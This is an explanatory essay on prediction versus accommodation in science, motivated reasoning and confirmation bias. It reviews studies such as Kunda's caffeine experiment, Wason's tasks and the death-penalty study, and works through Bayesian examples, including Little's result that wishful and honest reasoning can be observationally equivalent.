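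Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, objects that such examples resemble science very little, because they leave out how the forecasters arrived at their lists. In Syrjänen's own example, one geologist works out from accepted theory that a certain event makes an earthquake more likely and then finds records that confirm it, while another finds the pattern in the records and then notices that accepted theory explains it. Both rely on the same theory, records and background knowledge, all open to everyone, so it is hard to see why anyone should trust the first geologist's claim more.

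Maher also uses a real case, Mendeleev's periodic table of 1871, which contained 62 elements and predicted others, including eka-silicon. When chemists discovered gallium and then scandium, the evidence for eka-silicon grew only from 62 elements to 64, but scientists took the prediction far more seriously. Maher thinks this can only be because Mendeleev had successfully predicted gallium and scandium. Other historians and philosophers dispute what persuaded the scientists. Douglas and Magnus leave the question open, since Mendeleev's table also explained known facts elegantly.

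### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more specific reason to be wary of accommodation. Most data contain errors, and someone who *overfits* a hypothesis fits it so closely to the data that it fits the errors too.

Suppose a plant grows exactly 2 cm a week, and someone measures it with a ruler that is off by 1 cm each time. One person fits a straight line to the first four measurements. Another fits a cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers and so can pass through all four points.

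| Week | True height (cm) | Measured height (cm) | Straight line (cm) | Cubic curve (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | not yet measured | 9 | −5 |

The cubic passes through every measurement and the line passes through none, but the line's prediction for week five is off by 1 cm, while the cubic predicts a plant height of −5 cm.

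Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds her theory on some of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie has all the data from the start. If we can inspect both theories, they say, we don't need to know who predicted what, because we can judge each theory by a formula such as the Akaike Information Criterion. This takes a measure of how well the best curve of a given type fits the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters in that type of curve. But if we can't see the theories or how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, since an overfitted theory would probably have predicted the remaining data badly.

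Inferring Penny's method from her success depends on comparisons of likelihood, and one critic sees no good reason to accept one of these comparisons. Annie's position does seem less clear than Penny's. But if Annie's curve misses most of her data points by a little, as a careful person's would, the imperfect fit is a sign that she did not overfit.

Douglas and Magnus think Hitchcock and Sober overrate the formula. It holds only under assumptions that it can't be used to check, and people can manipulate its result. Someone could write three of the cubic's four numbers into the theory as if they had always been part of it, and then claim to have adjusted only one. A successful prediction gives some assurance that nobody has done this.

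Syrjänen worries instead that holding data back to test predictions leaves less for building the model, when more data is the usual remedy for overfitting. Among simple models about which we know little else, Syrjänen would choose one fitted to 500 data points over one fitted to 100 and then tested on another 100. Statisticians can also test a model on data they already have by fitting it to most of the data, checking it against the rest, and repeating this with a different portion held out each time.

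### Searching for a hypothesis, and searching for support

Accommodation is also risky when someone searches data for anything interesting, because a pattern can appear by chance. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, imagine researchers who set out to show that fruit improves digestion, find little, and then announce that kumquats do. If they checked 20 fruits that have no effect, and each had a 5% chance of looking effective by accident, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked effective.

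A researcher who names kumquats in advance can't switch to a fruit with better results, but can still drop awkward participants, try several measures, or stop collecting data once the result looks good. Syrjänen argues that these practices roughly cancel the advantage of prediction, and cites a simulation by Murphy and Aguinis in which the true size of an effect was 0.20. With small samples and 40% of researchers searching for the best support for a hypothesis they already had, the average reported effect rose to 0.258. When 40% searched for a strong result and then built a hypothesis around it, the average was 0.264. In the worst case, where 80% of researchers searched in these ways and could build hypotheses on results from anywhere in the field, the gap widened to 0.316 against 0.417. So predicting first and building the hypothesis afterward inflate effects by similar amounts only if such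 searching is fairly uncommon, which Syrjänen thinks it is, based on surveys of researchers about their own conduct.

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction. A scientist who has already announced a hypothesis has a motive to invent or distort data that fit it. If nobody had thought of the hypothesis when the scientist collected the data, nobody could have faked them to fit it. Other things being equal, we should therefore be more confident in accommodated data, and so in the hypothesis they support.

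A hypothesis might deserve 80% confidence if the reported data are accurate and 30% if they are not. Someone who is 98% sure of the data should give it 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30%, or 79%. Someone who is only 90% sure should give it 75%.

Dellsén's examples include Gregor Mendel, whose theory of inheritance implied three yellow peas for every green one. Mendel reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1, and the statistician R. A. Fisher later concluded that someone, perhaps an assistant, had doctored most of his data. Syrjänen replies that outright fabrication is too rare to matter much. But Dellsén's examples also include people who fool themselves. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays, a new kind of radiation that supposedly made electric sparks slightly brighter. N-rays do not exist, but more than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect.

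Dellsén accepts that prediction has advantages too, and thinks that in most cases both kinds of advantage are present, with no obvious way to tell which is greater. He also says the advantage of accommodation practically vanishes for people who gathered the data themselves, since they can be nearly certain that they did not fake them. That seems right about deliberate fraud, but people who gather their own data can still mislead themselves without knowing it, as Blondlot did with N-rays.

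### What the order is a sign of

Mortera and Thompson describe a murder case, adapted from a real one in California, in which the order of hypothesis and evidence matters a great deal. Police catch a man running from a park with a murdered drug dealer's blood on his clothes. He says he only witnessed the killing and that the killer was a huge Samoan man. Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the city's population. A DNA expert reports that blood at the scene from an unknown person has a profile about 300 times more probable if that person was Samoan.

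In Mortera and Thompson's model, the probability of guilt is 97% before counting the defendant's description of the killer or the DNA report. With both included, it falls to 36% if he described the killer without knowing about the report. If he had already heard about the report, it stays above 90%, because a guilty man would then have told the same story. The rest of the evidence counts the same in either order. For example, when he told his story doesn't affect how likely he was to be running from the park.

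So what matters is whether the defendant could have shaped his story to fit the report. The house buyer can ask the same about her explanation of the damp. Suppose she had four harmless causes in mind (the gutter, a window, a pipe and condensation) and would have accepted any that fitted. Suppose also that a damp patch fits each cause 90% of the time if that cause is the real one and 30% of the time if it isn't, independently of the others. At least one cause will then fit 97% of the time if one of the four is real, and 76% of the time if none is. Finding that some harmless cause fits therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If she had considered only the gutter, finding that it fitted would have a ratio of 3.

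If she remembers that the window, the pipe and the condensation didn't fit the evidence, she can take those failed guesses into account, and it no longer matters when she thought of the gutter. Knowing when she thought of it helps if she has lost track of what she tried. A guess she wrote down before the survey can't be one of several she went through afterwards, which is one reason scientists pre-register their hypotheses. But writing down "gutter" also gives her a guess to defend when she rings the surveyor.

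## Motivated reasoning and confirmation bias

If the buyer defends her guess about the gutter because she wants the house, that is motivated reasoning, which here means reasoning shaped by a directional goal. But she might have no interest in the house and defend the guess just as hard because it was the explanation she already had in mind, which would be confirmation bias. The two are often hard to separate in experiments because people usually already believe what they want to be true.

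### Kunda's theory

In the 1970s many psychologists doubted that wishes affected reasoning. A student who fails a test and calls it unfair may be protecting her pride, but if she has usually done well, her past results also give her a reason to suspect the test. Kunda argued in 1990 that wishes do affect conclusions, by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses.

Researchers usually create an accuracy goal by making the consequences of a wrong answer worse without making any particular answer more attractive. For example, they tell participants that they will have to justify their judgements to other people. Participants then consider more alternatives, rely less on first impressions, and are less influenced by ethnic stereotypes when marking essays. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this worked if participants were told before they saw the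 information, but not if they were told afterwards, just before giving a judgement, so the goal seems to change how people take information in.

Trying to be accurate helps only if a person knows a better method and can call it to mind. Urging people to be accurate does not eliminate hindsight bias, the belief that whatever happened was bound to happen. Trying to be accurate can even make reasoning worse. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to irrelevant details than other participants did.

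A person with a directional goal searches memory for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and may combine what they find into a new theory. Someone who wants to do well at university might remember past successes more readily than failures, then work out why a personality like theirs suits academic work. They don't notice that a different goal would have brought different memories to mind and might have led them to justify the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier psychologists.

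Goals may affect which rules people apply as well as which facts they recall. In a 1987 experiment, participants read that a witness had seen a green taxi in a hit-and-run accident. They also learned how reliable the witness was and what share of the taxis were green. People usually ignore the share of green taxis. But participants who answered as if they were the green taxi company's lawyer used it, and thought it much less likely that a green taxi was responsible when green taxis were rare. Kunda warns that these participants may simply have thought harder. Ruling that out would require showing that people drop the rule when it hurts their side.

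The theory also holds that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they give up the conclusion. When experimenters told a group of mostly extraverted students that introverts do better academically, the students rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as extraverts.

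In a study by William Klein and Kunda, people built such a justification. Participants expected to play a history quiz with or against a man who had just got a perfect score on some sample questions. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to play with him. They also thought that luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student was better at it, both of which made his score less impressive. They still rated him above average. Similarly, the house buyer can persuade herself that the damp comes from the gutter, but not that the wall is dry.

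Kunda suspected that trying to be accurate could increase bias in someone who also wants a particular conclusion, because the extra thinking would produce more justifications for that conclusion. As of 1990, nobody had seriously tested this.

### Search and scrutiny

Wanting a conclusion to be true can affect which evidence a person looks for. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge let participants choose which arguments about gun control and affirmative action to read, telling them only which organisation each argument came from. Participants tended to choose organisations on their own side. In 2009, William Hart and colleagues pooled the research on such choices and found an average preference for agreeable information of 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

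The preference varies a lot between studies, though, and a person who reads the other side isn't necessarily being fair to it. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that people may read opposing material to keep an eye on their opponents. Highly prejudiced people pay close attention to facts that contradict a stereotype so that they can explain them away. So what someone has read is weak evidence of whether they reasoned toward a conclusion they wanted.

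People also scrutinise unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. In the best-known demonstration, Kunda's 1987 caffeine experiment, men and women read an article reporting that caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while consumption made no difference among men. The comparison with men helps address another explanation, that heavy consumers might have doubted the article because they already believed caffeine was safe. Men who consumed a lot presumably held the same beliefs, so they should have doubted it too. The difference among women also disappeared when Kunda used an article that described only mild health problems.

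In a later experiment, Kunda and a colleague told some people about a study that found caffeine helped a serious disease progress, and told others that the study found caffeine hindered the disease. Heavy caffeine consumers doubted the first version and light consumers doubted the second. Both groups listed fewer strengths in the study's methods than people whom the result didn't threaten. They could still tell the strong parts of the method from the weak ones, but they rated every part lower.

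In *Motivated Thinking*, Molden and Higgins describe an experiment by Peter Ditto and colleagues that also varied the quality of the evidence. All participants were told they had tested positive for TAA, an enzyme the experimenters had made up. Some were told that TAA was good for their health and others that it was bad. Some were told that the test gave a false positive 10% of the time, and others 0.05%. If the test never misses the enzyme, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10 in the first case and 2,000 in the second. People who thought TAA was harmful largely dismissed the weaker test and trusted the stronger one only somewhat more, which was too sceptical for such an accurate test. People who thought it was beneficial ignored the difference in quality and trusted both tests highly and about equally.

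Criticising unfavourable evidence takes effort. Molden and Higgins report that people examine such evidence for longer and think of more reasons why it might be unreliable, but are much less critical of it if the experimenters give them something else to think about.

### When the search stops

In 1992 Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva for TAA, an enzyme whose absence was supposedly a sign of future illness. Each student put saliva on a strip of yellow paper. The researchers told some students that the strip would turn green if they had the enzyme, so a strip that stayed yellow was bad news. They told others that it would turn green if they lacked the enzyme, so a yellow strip was good news. The strip was ordinary paper and stayed yellow for everyone. The students had to seal it in an envelope as soon as they were sure the result was complete.

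Students for whom yellow was bad news took almost 30 seconds longer to seal the envelope, and 52% of them retested the result in some way, compared with 18% of the others. They also thought of more unusual things in their recent lives that might have affected the test. Kunda suggests that students in similar experiments may have some reason to doubt an unfavorable result, because they tend to think they are healthier than average.

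Ditto and Lopez found the same pattern in judgements of other people. According to Decision Science News, participants who disliked a student turned over a few cards of information about him and stopped, while those who liked him kept looking for something nice to say.

A *stopping rule* determines when a search for evidence or an analysis ends. An uneven stopping rule can mislead even a person who reads every piece of evidence fairly. Suppose the house buyer can ask up to three builders whether the damp wall is sound. Each builder has a 2 in 3 chance of being right, independently of the others. She starts at even odds that the wall is sound, and each opinion should double or halve those odds. She will buy the house if she ends up thinking the wall is more likely sound than rotten.

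| How she searches | Chance she buys if the wall is rotten | Chance she buys if the wall is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Asks all three builders and counts every opinion | 26% | 74% |
| Counts every opinion, but stops as soon as the total favours "sound" | 41% | 81% |
| Stops at the first builder who says "sound", and forgets any earlier ones | 70% | 96% |

The 41% comes from two ways of being wrongly reassured. If the wall is rotten, the first builder has a 1 in 3 chance of calling it sound, in which case she stops asking. If the first builder says "rotten", she can still be reassured if the next two both say "sound". The probability of that sequence is 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 2 in 27. Adding the two probabilities gives 11 in 27, or about 41%.

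In the second row of the table, she interprets every opinion correctly and has the right level of confidence. Whenever she buys, she puts the odds that the house is sound at 2 to 1, or 67%, which is what the opinions she has heard support. Conservation of expected evidence also holds, since her final probabilities average 50%. But she asks the other two builders only if the first says "rotten". If the first says "sound", she never hears the two opinions that could have lowered her to 33% or raised her to 89%. This makes her buy more rotten houses. In the third row her beliefs are also wrong, because she is 67% confident after two builders have said "rotten" and one "sound", when she should be at 33%.

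### Memory and the standard of proof

The third row depends on forgetting, and wishes can affect memory too. In experiments from 1990, students who had learned that introversion leads to success recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster, than students who had learned that extraversion does. People may also distort what they remember. Molden and Higgins describe a study in which participants saw a video of a student and learned his midterm marks, then later his final marks. Those who liked him remembered some of the midterm marks as lower than they were, so that he seemed to have improved, while those who disliked him remembered some as higher.

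But a person who wants to reject an argument may have to remember it. In one study, people who had apparently failed an intelligence test recalled more of the arguments in favour of such tests than people who had passed, perhaps because they had been trying to refute them. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people remembered agreeable information better overall, but the effect was small and varied a lot between studies. Selective memory probably has the weakest support of the five mechanisms.

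The remaining mechanism is the choice of how much evidence to require. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about a claim they dislike. The answer to the first question is often yes, because nearly any claim has some evidence in its favour, and the answer to the second is often no, because nearly any body of evidence has some flaw.

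Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this with a logic puzzle that only about 20% of people usually solve. They first gave 44 students a questionnaire that classified them as having strong or mild emotions. Some of the students then had to test the claim that everyone with mild emotions in a certain group had died early. They saw four cards, each representing one person, with the person's emotions on one side and age at death on the other. The visible sides read "mild", "strong", "early death" and "late death", and the students had to choose two cards to turn over.

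The right cards to choose are "mild" and "late death", because only those could reveal someone with mild emotions who died late. Most people choose "mild" but overlook "late death". The other students tested the claim that everyone with strong emotions had died early, so the right cards for them were "strong" and "late death".

Eleven of 24 students (46%) chose correctly when the claim implied that they would die early, compared with 2 of 20 (10%) when it implied this only about other people. In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes and could turn over as many cards as they liked. Of those testing an unflattering stereotype about their own group, 52% chose correctly, compared with 16% of everyone else. Familiarity can't explain the difference, since students did no better with flattering stereotypes about their own groups.

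These experiments were small, but the differences were large. The results show that a directional goal can sometimes improve reasoning. Students who wanted the claim to be false looked for the case that would refute it, which is what the puzzle requires. Offering people money for the right answer doesn't have this effect. Dawson and colleagues doubt that the threatened students had become better at logic generally. They also say that people who dislike a claim usually accept it eventually if the evidence is strong enough.

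### Confirmation bias without a wish

Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour a belief already held, whether or not one wants it to be true. In a 1979 experiment, participants read a detailed account of someone's behaviour. A few days later, the experimenters asked some of them whether this person would suit a job for an extravert, and asked others about a job for an introvert. Participants mostly recalled facts that fitted the job they were asked about, and rated the person as more suitable for it than the other group did. They had no reason to want either answer and no belief beforehand, since they got the hypothesis from the question.

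In 1960, the British psychologist Peter Wason published a simple example of confirmation bias. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted, until they felt confident enough to announce the rule. A typical participant guesses that the numbers go up by two, tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hears that both fit, and announces the guess. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because that set fits even though it doesn't go up by two. Only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right without first announcing a wrong one.

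Many people took this to show that participants were avoiding evidence against their guesses. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that participants were using a *positive test strategy*, which means checking cases that should have the property if the hypothesis is true. A positive test can refute a hypothesis. If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a participant who expected numbers going up by two could have tried 1, 3, 5, and the answer "no" would have refuted the guess. The strategy failed in Wason's task because every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so no positive test of that guess could have produced a "no".

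Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests, which check cases where the hypothesis predicts the property, are often the better way to find a mistake, especially when the property is rare and the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really have it. Suppose 10 of the 100 houses in a village have dry rot, and a surveyor thinks they are exactly the 10 houses with musty cellars. In fact, only 7 of the musty houses have rot, and so do 3 of the other 90. If she inspects a musty house, she has a 30% chance of finding that her theory is wrong, compared with about 3% if she inspects one of the others.

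The positive test strategy causes more trouble when the evidence is already in someone's memory and points both ways, as in the job experiment. People who look for facts that fit their hypothesis will find some, and may stop there. Kunda suggested that motivated reasoning might work in the same way. Perhaps a wish only leads a person to ask "Is my date nice?" instead of "Is my date dull?", and they then test that hypothesis as they would any other. In that case, motivated reasoning would be confirmation bias applied to a hypothesis that the person chose because of a wish.

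Kunda also thought that wanting a conclusion might lead people to keep asking questions until they get the answer they want, but in 1990 she considered the evidence too thin to say whether it does. For example, a person who dislikes a study could ask whether the method is faulty, then whether the researcher is incompetent, then whether the results are weak, and stop only when one of the answers is yes. The students who retested their saliva after bad news seem to have done something similar.

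### Separating wishes from beliefs

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper's 1979 death-penalty study is probably the most famous experiment on how people treat opposing evidence, but it doesn't separate the effects of wishes from those of beliefs. Of the 48 students they recruited, half supported the death penalty and thought it deterred murder, and half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two invented studies with opposite results. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared murder rates in 10 pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. The experimenters varied which method produced which result, so the quality of the methods couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

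Both supporters and opponents thought the study supporting their own view was better. They criticized the opposing study's sample or its failure to control for other factors, but more readily accepted the same method when it gave the result they expected. After reading both studies, each group said its original view had grown stronger.

Kunda notes that both groups of students at first moved toward a single study's conclusion, even if they disliked it, when they had seen only its result and had not yet read any details or criticisms of its method. This fits her claim that people accept unwelcome evidence if they can't find a way to refute it. It also makes the experiment weaker evidence about what people do unprompted, since the experimenters supplied the criticisms.

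A supporter of the death penalty might reject a study that opposes her view because she wants the penalty to work, or because results that contradict her beliefs seem more likely to be mistaken. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of wanting a conclusion. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, studied people's tendency to think that success requires the qualities they happen to have. Participants showed this tendency only when the experiment put pressure on their self-esteem. Since the experimenters controlled the pressure, differences in earlier beliefs are unlikely to explain the result.

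Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto tried more directly to separate the effects of belief and desire. Participants said whether they thought a policy was effective and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy, and only some of them knew its result. Both their beliefs and their wishes contributed to bias in their judgments. The two effects can't be fully separated, though, because some participants may have believed the policy worked because they supported it, or the reverse.

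### Which findings have held up

The finding that people evaluate evidence unevenly has held up best. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) describes a common type of experiment in which people rate identical information more favourably when it supports their politics. A meta-analysis by the same group pooled 51 such experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, and found similar levels of bias among American liberals and conservatives. Many researchers have also replicated the finding that most people get Wason's two tasks wrong. People's preference for reading what they agree with is fairly well established too.

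The finding that opposing evidence makes people more extreme has much weaker support. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked the students how much their views had changed, instead of measuring the views before and after. When Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, people on both sides tended to shift their views toward the evidence they saw. Hutmacher and colleagues also cite several studies in which people changed their beliefs in response to evidence. It seems that people rate unwelcome studies as worse but usually don't become surer of their own views after reading them.

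Some of the older evidence for Kunda's theory has also weakened. She said that the most extensive evidence for directional goals came from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. In the standard experiment, people write or say something they disagree with, and their attitudes then shift toward it. The shift supposedly happens only if they feel they had a choice, because otherwise the act doesn't make them look foolish to themselves. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication by 39 laboratories with nearly 5,000 participants. Attitudes shifted, but having a choice made no clear difference. This weakens the explanation that people were protecting their self-image, though it doesn't affect the caffeine or saliva experiments.

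Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that the basic effect of motivated reasoning is robust across many settings and methods. But they want researchers to replicate the core findings more systematically and design experiments that avoid the weaknesses of earlier ones.

### What remains in dispute

Psychologists disagree about what triggers motivated reasoning. Kunda thought that any wish about the outcome could trigger it, including the wish to keep enjoying coffee. Others think that the conclusion has to matter to a person's identity. On that view, someone rejects a study about the dangers of coffee because being a coffee drinker is part of who they are, and a person who merely likes the taste would be less biased. Hutmacher and colleagues find this plausible, but mention experiments in which people show a similar bias while learning which of several abstract options pays best, a task that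 has nothing to do with identity. Nobody knows whether the same mental process produces the bias in both cases.

Even if identity is what matters, researchers still have to decide which part of it to measure. A conservative who rejects a study of climate policy might be defending an opinion about the climate or a broader worldview about government and markets. More information might change that person's mind if only the opinion is at stake, but an argument about protecting God's creation might work better if the worldview is. Worldview only roughly predicts what an individual thinks, though, since some conservatives strongly favour climate policies.

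Studies also disagree on whether clever people are more or less prone to motivated reasoning. Some find that people with better scientific reasoning are less biased, while others find that they use their ability to defend what they already think. Recent studies of several personality traits found no consistent differences in how prone people are to motivated reasoning.

Two main accounts describe how motivated reasoning works. Kunda argues that people use different arguments and rules depending on which conclusion they want. Ditto argues that they mainly think harder about bad news and accept good news quickly. Both can be true of the same person. For example, the women in the caffeine experiments might have spent longer on the article and also chosen stricter rules for judging it.

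Researchers also disagree about whether people's goals affect the last step, when they revise a belief after gathering and judging the evidence. Several experiments suggest that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Critics reply that the design of these experiments can produce this pattern even when people treat both kinds of news alike. Some also argue that goals can't affect this step, and that all the bias enters earlier. If they are right, the house buyer who wants to believe that the wall is sound can influence her belief only by choosing which builders to ring, how hard to question them, and when to stop.

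### A pessimist

Suppose a man has headaches and dreads having a brain tumour. He spends his evenings reading about tumours, notices each symptom that matches his own, and forgets the ones that don't. When a doctor tells him he is fine, he books an appointment with another. What he looks for, what he remembers and when he stops looking all favour the conclusion he dreads.

The man's reasoning shows confirmation bias, which requires only a belief, not a wish. Whether it is also motivated reasoning is harder to say. The students in Dawson and colleagues' experiment looked for evidence against a claim that implied they would die early. The man does the reverse, asking "Can I believe this?" about the tumour and "Must I believe this?" about the all-clear.

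But someone can aim to reach a conclusion while hoping it is false. The man may want to expect the worst so that bad news can't surprise him. Or he may think of himself as a realist who doesn't fall for reassurance, and be protecting that identity much as the coffee drinker protects his. Either way, he has a directional goal, so his reasoning is motivated.

But he may have no such goal. Fear might just keep the question "Is it a tumour?" in his mind, and the positive test strategy would then lead him to matching symptoms. We could test this by asking him whether a stranger with the same headaches has a tumour, much as Kunda used men for comparison in the caffeine experiment. If he reads the stranger's symptoms in the same way, the question alone may explain his bias. If he concludes that only he has a tumour, his own stake in the answer is probably affecting his reasoning.

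His behaviour may also be less biased than it looks. Missing a tumour is far worse than wasting an afternoon at a clinic, so a second opinion could be worth having even if he thought the chance of a tumour was only 1%. That would justify booking the second appointment, but not believing that he probably has a tumour.

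## Why biased and honest reasoning can produce the same beliefs

The man with headaches distrusted the doctor who told him he was fine. If he was already nearly certain he had a tumour, some distrust made sense, because a doctor who misses a tumour is probably not a very good doctor. Anyone with a firm opinion can reason this way, which makes many experiments on motivated reasoning, including the death-penalty study, hard to interpret.

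### When distrust is honest

Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She reads a study that concludes it doesn't. She knows nothing about the researchers and thinks their method has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound method always gives the right answer, and an unsound one gives each answer half the time.

She thinks an unsound method had a 50% chance of producing this result and a sound one only a 5% chance, so she should lower her estimate that the method is sound from 50% to 9%. A second reader, who is 95% sure that the death penalty does not deter murder, should raise the same estimate from 50% to 66%. They now disagree sharply about the quality of the same study, though neither has let a wish affect the calculation.

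The first reader should still move toward the study's conclusion. The result is three times as probable if the death penalty doesn't deter murder as it is if it does (75% against 25%), so her confidence that it does should fall from 95% to 86%. A rise in her confidence would be more suspicious, but that seldom happens. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) cites experiments by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter that covered 52 political topics and more than 10,000 people and found no cases of it.

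An honest person with an extreme prior will hardly seem to change their mind. Someone who is 99.9% sure that an election was rigged, and who then hears evidence ten times more probable if it was fair, should still be 99% sure. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* (2022) offers this kind of explanation for why some Americans still believed that the 2020 presidential election was rigged after courts had thrown out one lawsuit after another. It doesn't explain why they were so sure to begin with.

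### Beliefs about the climate

Researchers often study motivated reasoning about climate change because Americans' views on it divide by party. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) argues that very little of this research shows that a desire to reach a particular conclusion shaped people's reasoning. To show that, researchers would need evidence that people had such a desire and that they handled the information in a way that served it. Most studies' results could be explained equally well by people wanting the truth but trusting different sources.

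In one study, people who were certain that the world was warming later used less conservative media. They may have been avoiding disagreement or choosing the outlets they thought most accurate. In another, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans that humans were changing the climate, but did not persuade knowledgeable Republicans. Those Republicans may have been defending their opinion, or they may have had little faith in climate scientists.

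Even when a message backfires, its audience may be reasoning honestly. In one experiment, Republicans read one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change, and three of the messages reduced readers' support for it. A listener who thinks a politician is well informed but has goals opposite to her own can reasonably treat his advice as a reason to do the reverse.

Druckman and McGrath conclude that motivated reasoning about the climate is hard to identify, not that it is rare. They think it matters in practice whether someone distrusts the messenger or is protecting a belief, because the first person might listen to a different messenger and the second might not listen to anyone. They also warn that people who aim to be accurate may still get the wrong answer. On unusually warm days, for example, people of all political views become more likely to believe in climate change,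 although one warm day is almost no evidence about it.

But people's trust in a source may itself depend on what they want to believe. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little models people who care directly about only a few core beliefs and distort their other beliefs to keep them all consistent. The house buyer has no particular wish to distrust her surveyor, but she might come to distrust him if he said the wall was rotten.

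### A wish that works like a prior

Andrew Little, a political scientist, proved that biased and honest reasoning can be impossible to tell apart from the resulting beliefs alone. In a preprint, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, and again in a 2025 article, he considers people who want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. Under certain assumptions, for each of these people, an honest reasoner with some different prior would end up with exactly the same beliefs after any possible evidence.

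The proof is short if the wish multiplies a person's odds by a fixed number, *k*. Bayes' rule gives an honest reasoner odds of prior × likelihood ratio, and the wishful reasoner multiplies the result by *k*. But the order of multiplication makes no difference:

*k* × (prior odds × likelihood ratio) = (*k* × prior odds) × likelihood ratio

The right-hand side is what an honest reasoner would get by starting with a prior *k* times as high.

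For example, the house buyer's experience supports even odds that the damp comes from the gutter, but she doubles them to 2 to 1 because she wants this to be true. The buyer described earlier, who had seen water pouring over the gutter's edge, had honest odds of 2 to 1 before the survey. The likelihood ratio is 3 if the patch is found below a joint in the gutter and 1/7 if it is found anywhere else. The table shows the confidence each buyer would have in the gutter explanation.

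| What the surveyor reports | No wish, prior odds 1 to 1 | Wish doubles the odds, prior odds 1 to 1 | No wish, prior odds 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The patch is below a joint | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| The patch is not below a joint | 12.5% | 22% | 22% |

The last two columns would still match after any number of further reports. The wishful buyer also passes the tests from earlier sections. Her confidence falls sharply if the patch is in the wrong place, so her conclusion depends on the evidence. If she also predicts the surveyor's findings from her inflated starting point, she satisfies conservation of expected evidence.

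Little stresses that the result can neither prove nor rule out bias. Someone's reactions to evidence can't show that she was biased if an honest person with a different prior would have reacted the same way. But finding such a prior doesn't show that she was unbiased, because the same calculation would produce one for a biased person too. The wishful buyer's beliefs, for example, were exactly what Bayes' rule requires of someone who started at 67%.

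### What the proof assumes

Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, sets out the reasoning that leads to a fixed multiplier. A person pays a penalty for believing something other than what the evidence supports, and gets some pleasure from believing what she likes. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of *p*, she adopts a probability of *q*, and *w* measures how much she would enjoy being certain that the claim is true rather than certain that it is false. With only two possibilities, she chooses the *q* that maximises

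*w* × *q* − [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

The part in square brackets is the penalty. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *e*^*w* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

So the wish multiplies the honest odds by *e*^*w*, whatever those odds are. A *w* of about 0.69 doubles them.

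This depends on her pleasure rising steadily with *q*. Bronnikov notes that people who care about particular features of their beliefs may have no honest double. Suppose a buyer can't bear to put the probability of the gutter explanation below 50%. She would put it at 75% if the patch were below a joint and stop at 50% if it weren't, so her odds would be three times higher in the first case. The odds of any honest buyer who accepts the same likelihood ratios would differ by a factor of 21 between the same two cases.

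The wish must also have the same strength throughout, and the person must apply it only once. If the buyer doubled her odds after every conversation and treated the result as her new starting point, five uninformative conversations would multiply her odds by 32, while an honest buyer's odds would not change.

The wish might instead change how much weight she gives to the evidence. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that a person's politics influence this weight, called the likelihood ratio, in politically motivated reasoning, while the prior belief influences it in confirmation bias. Kahan adds that politics may shape both the prior and the likelihood ratio, in which case a political motive will look like confirmation bias.

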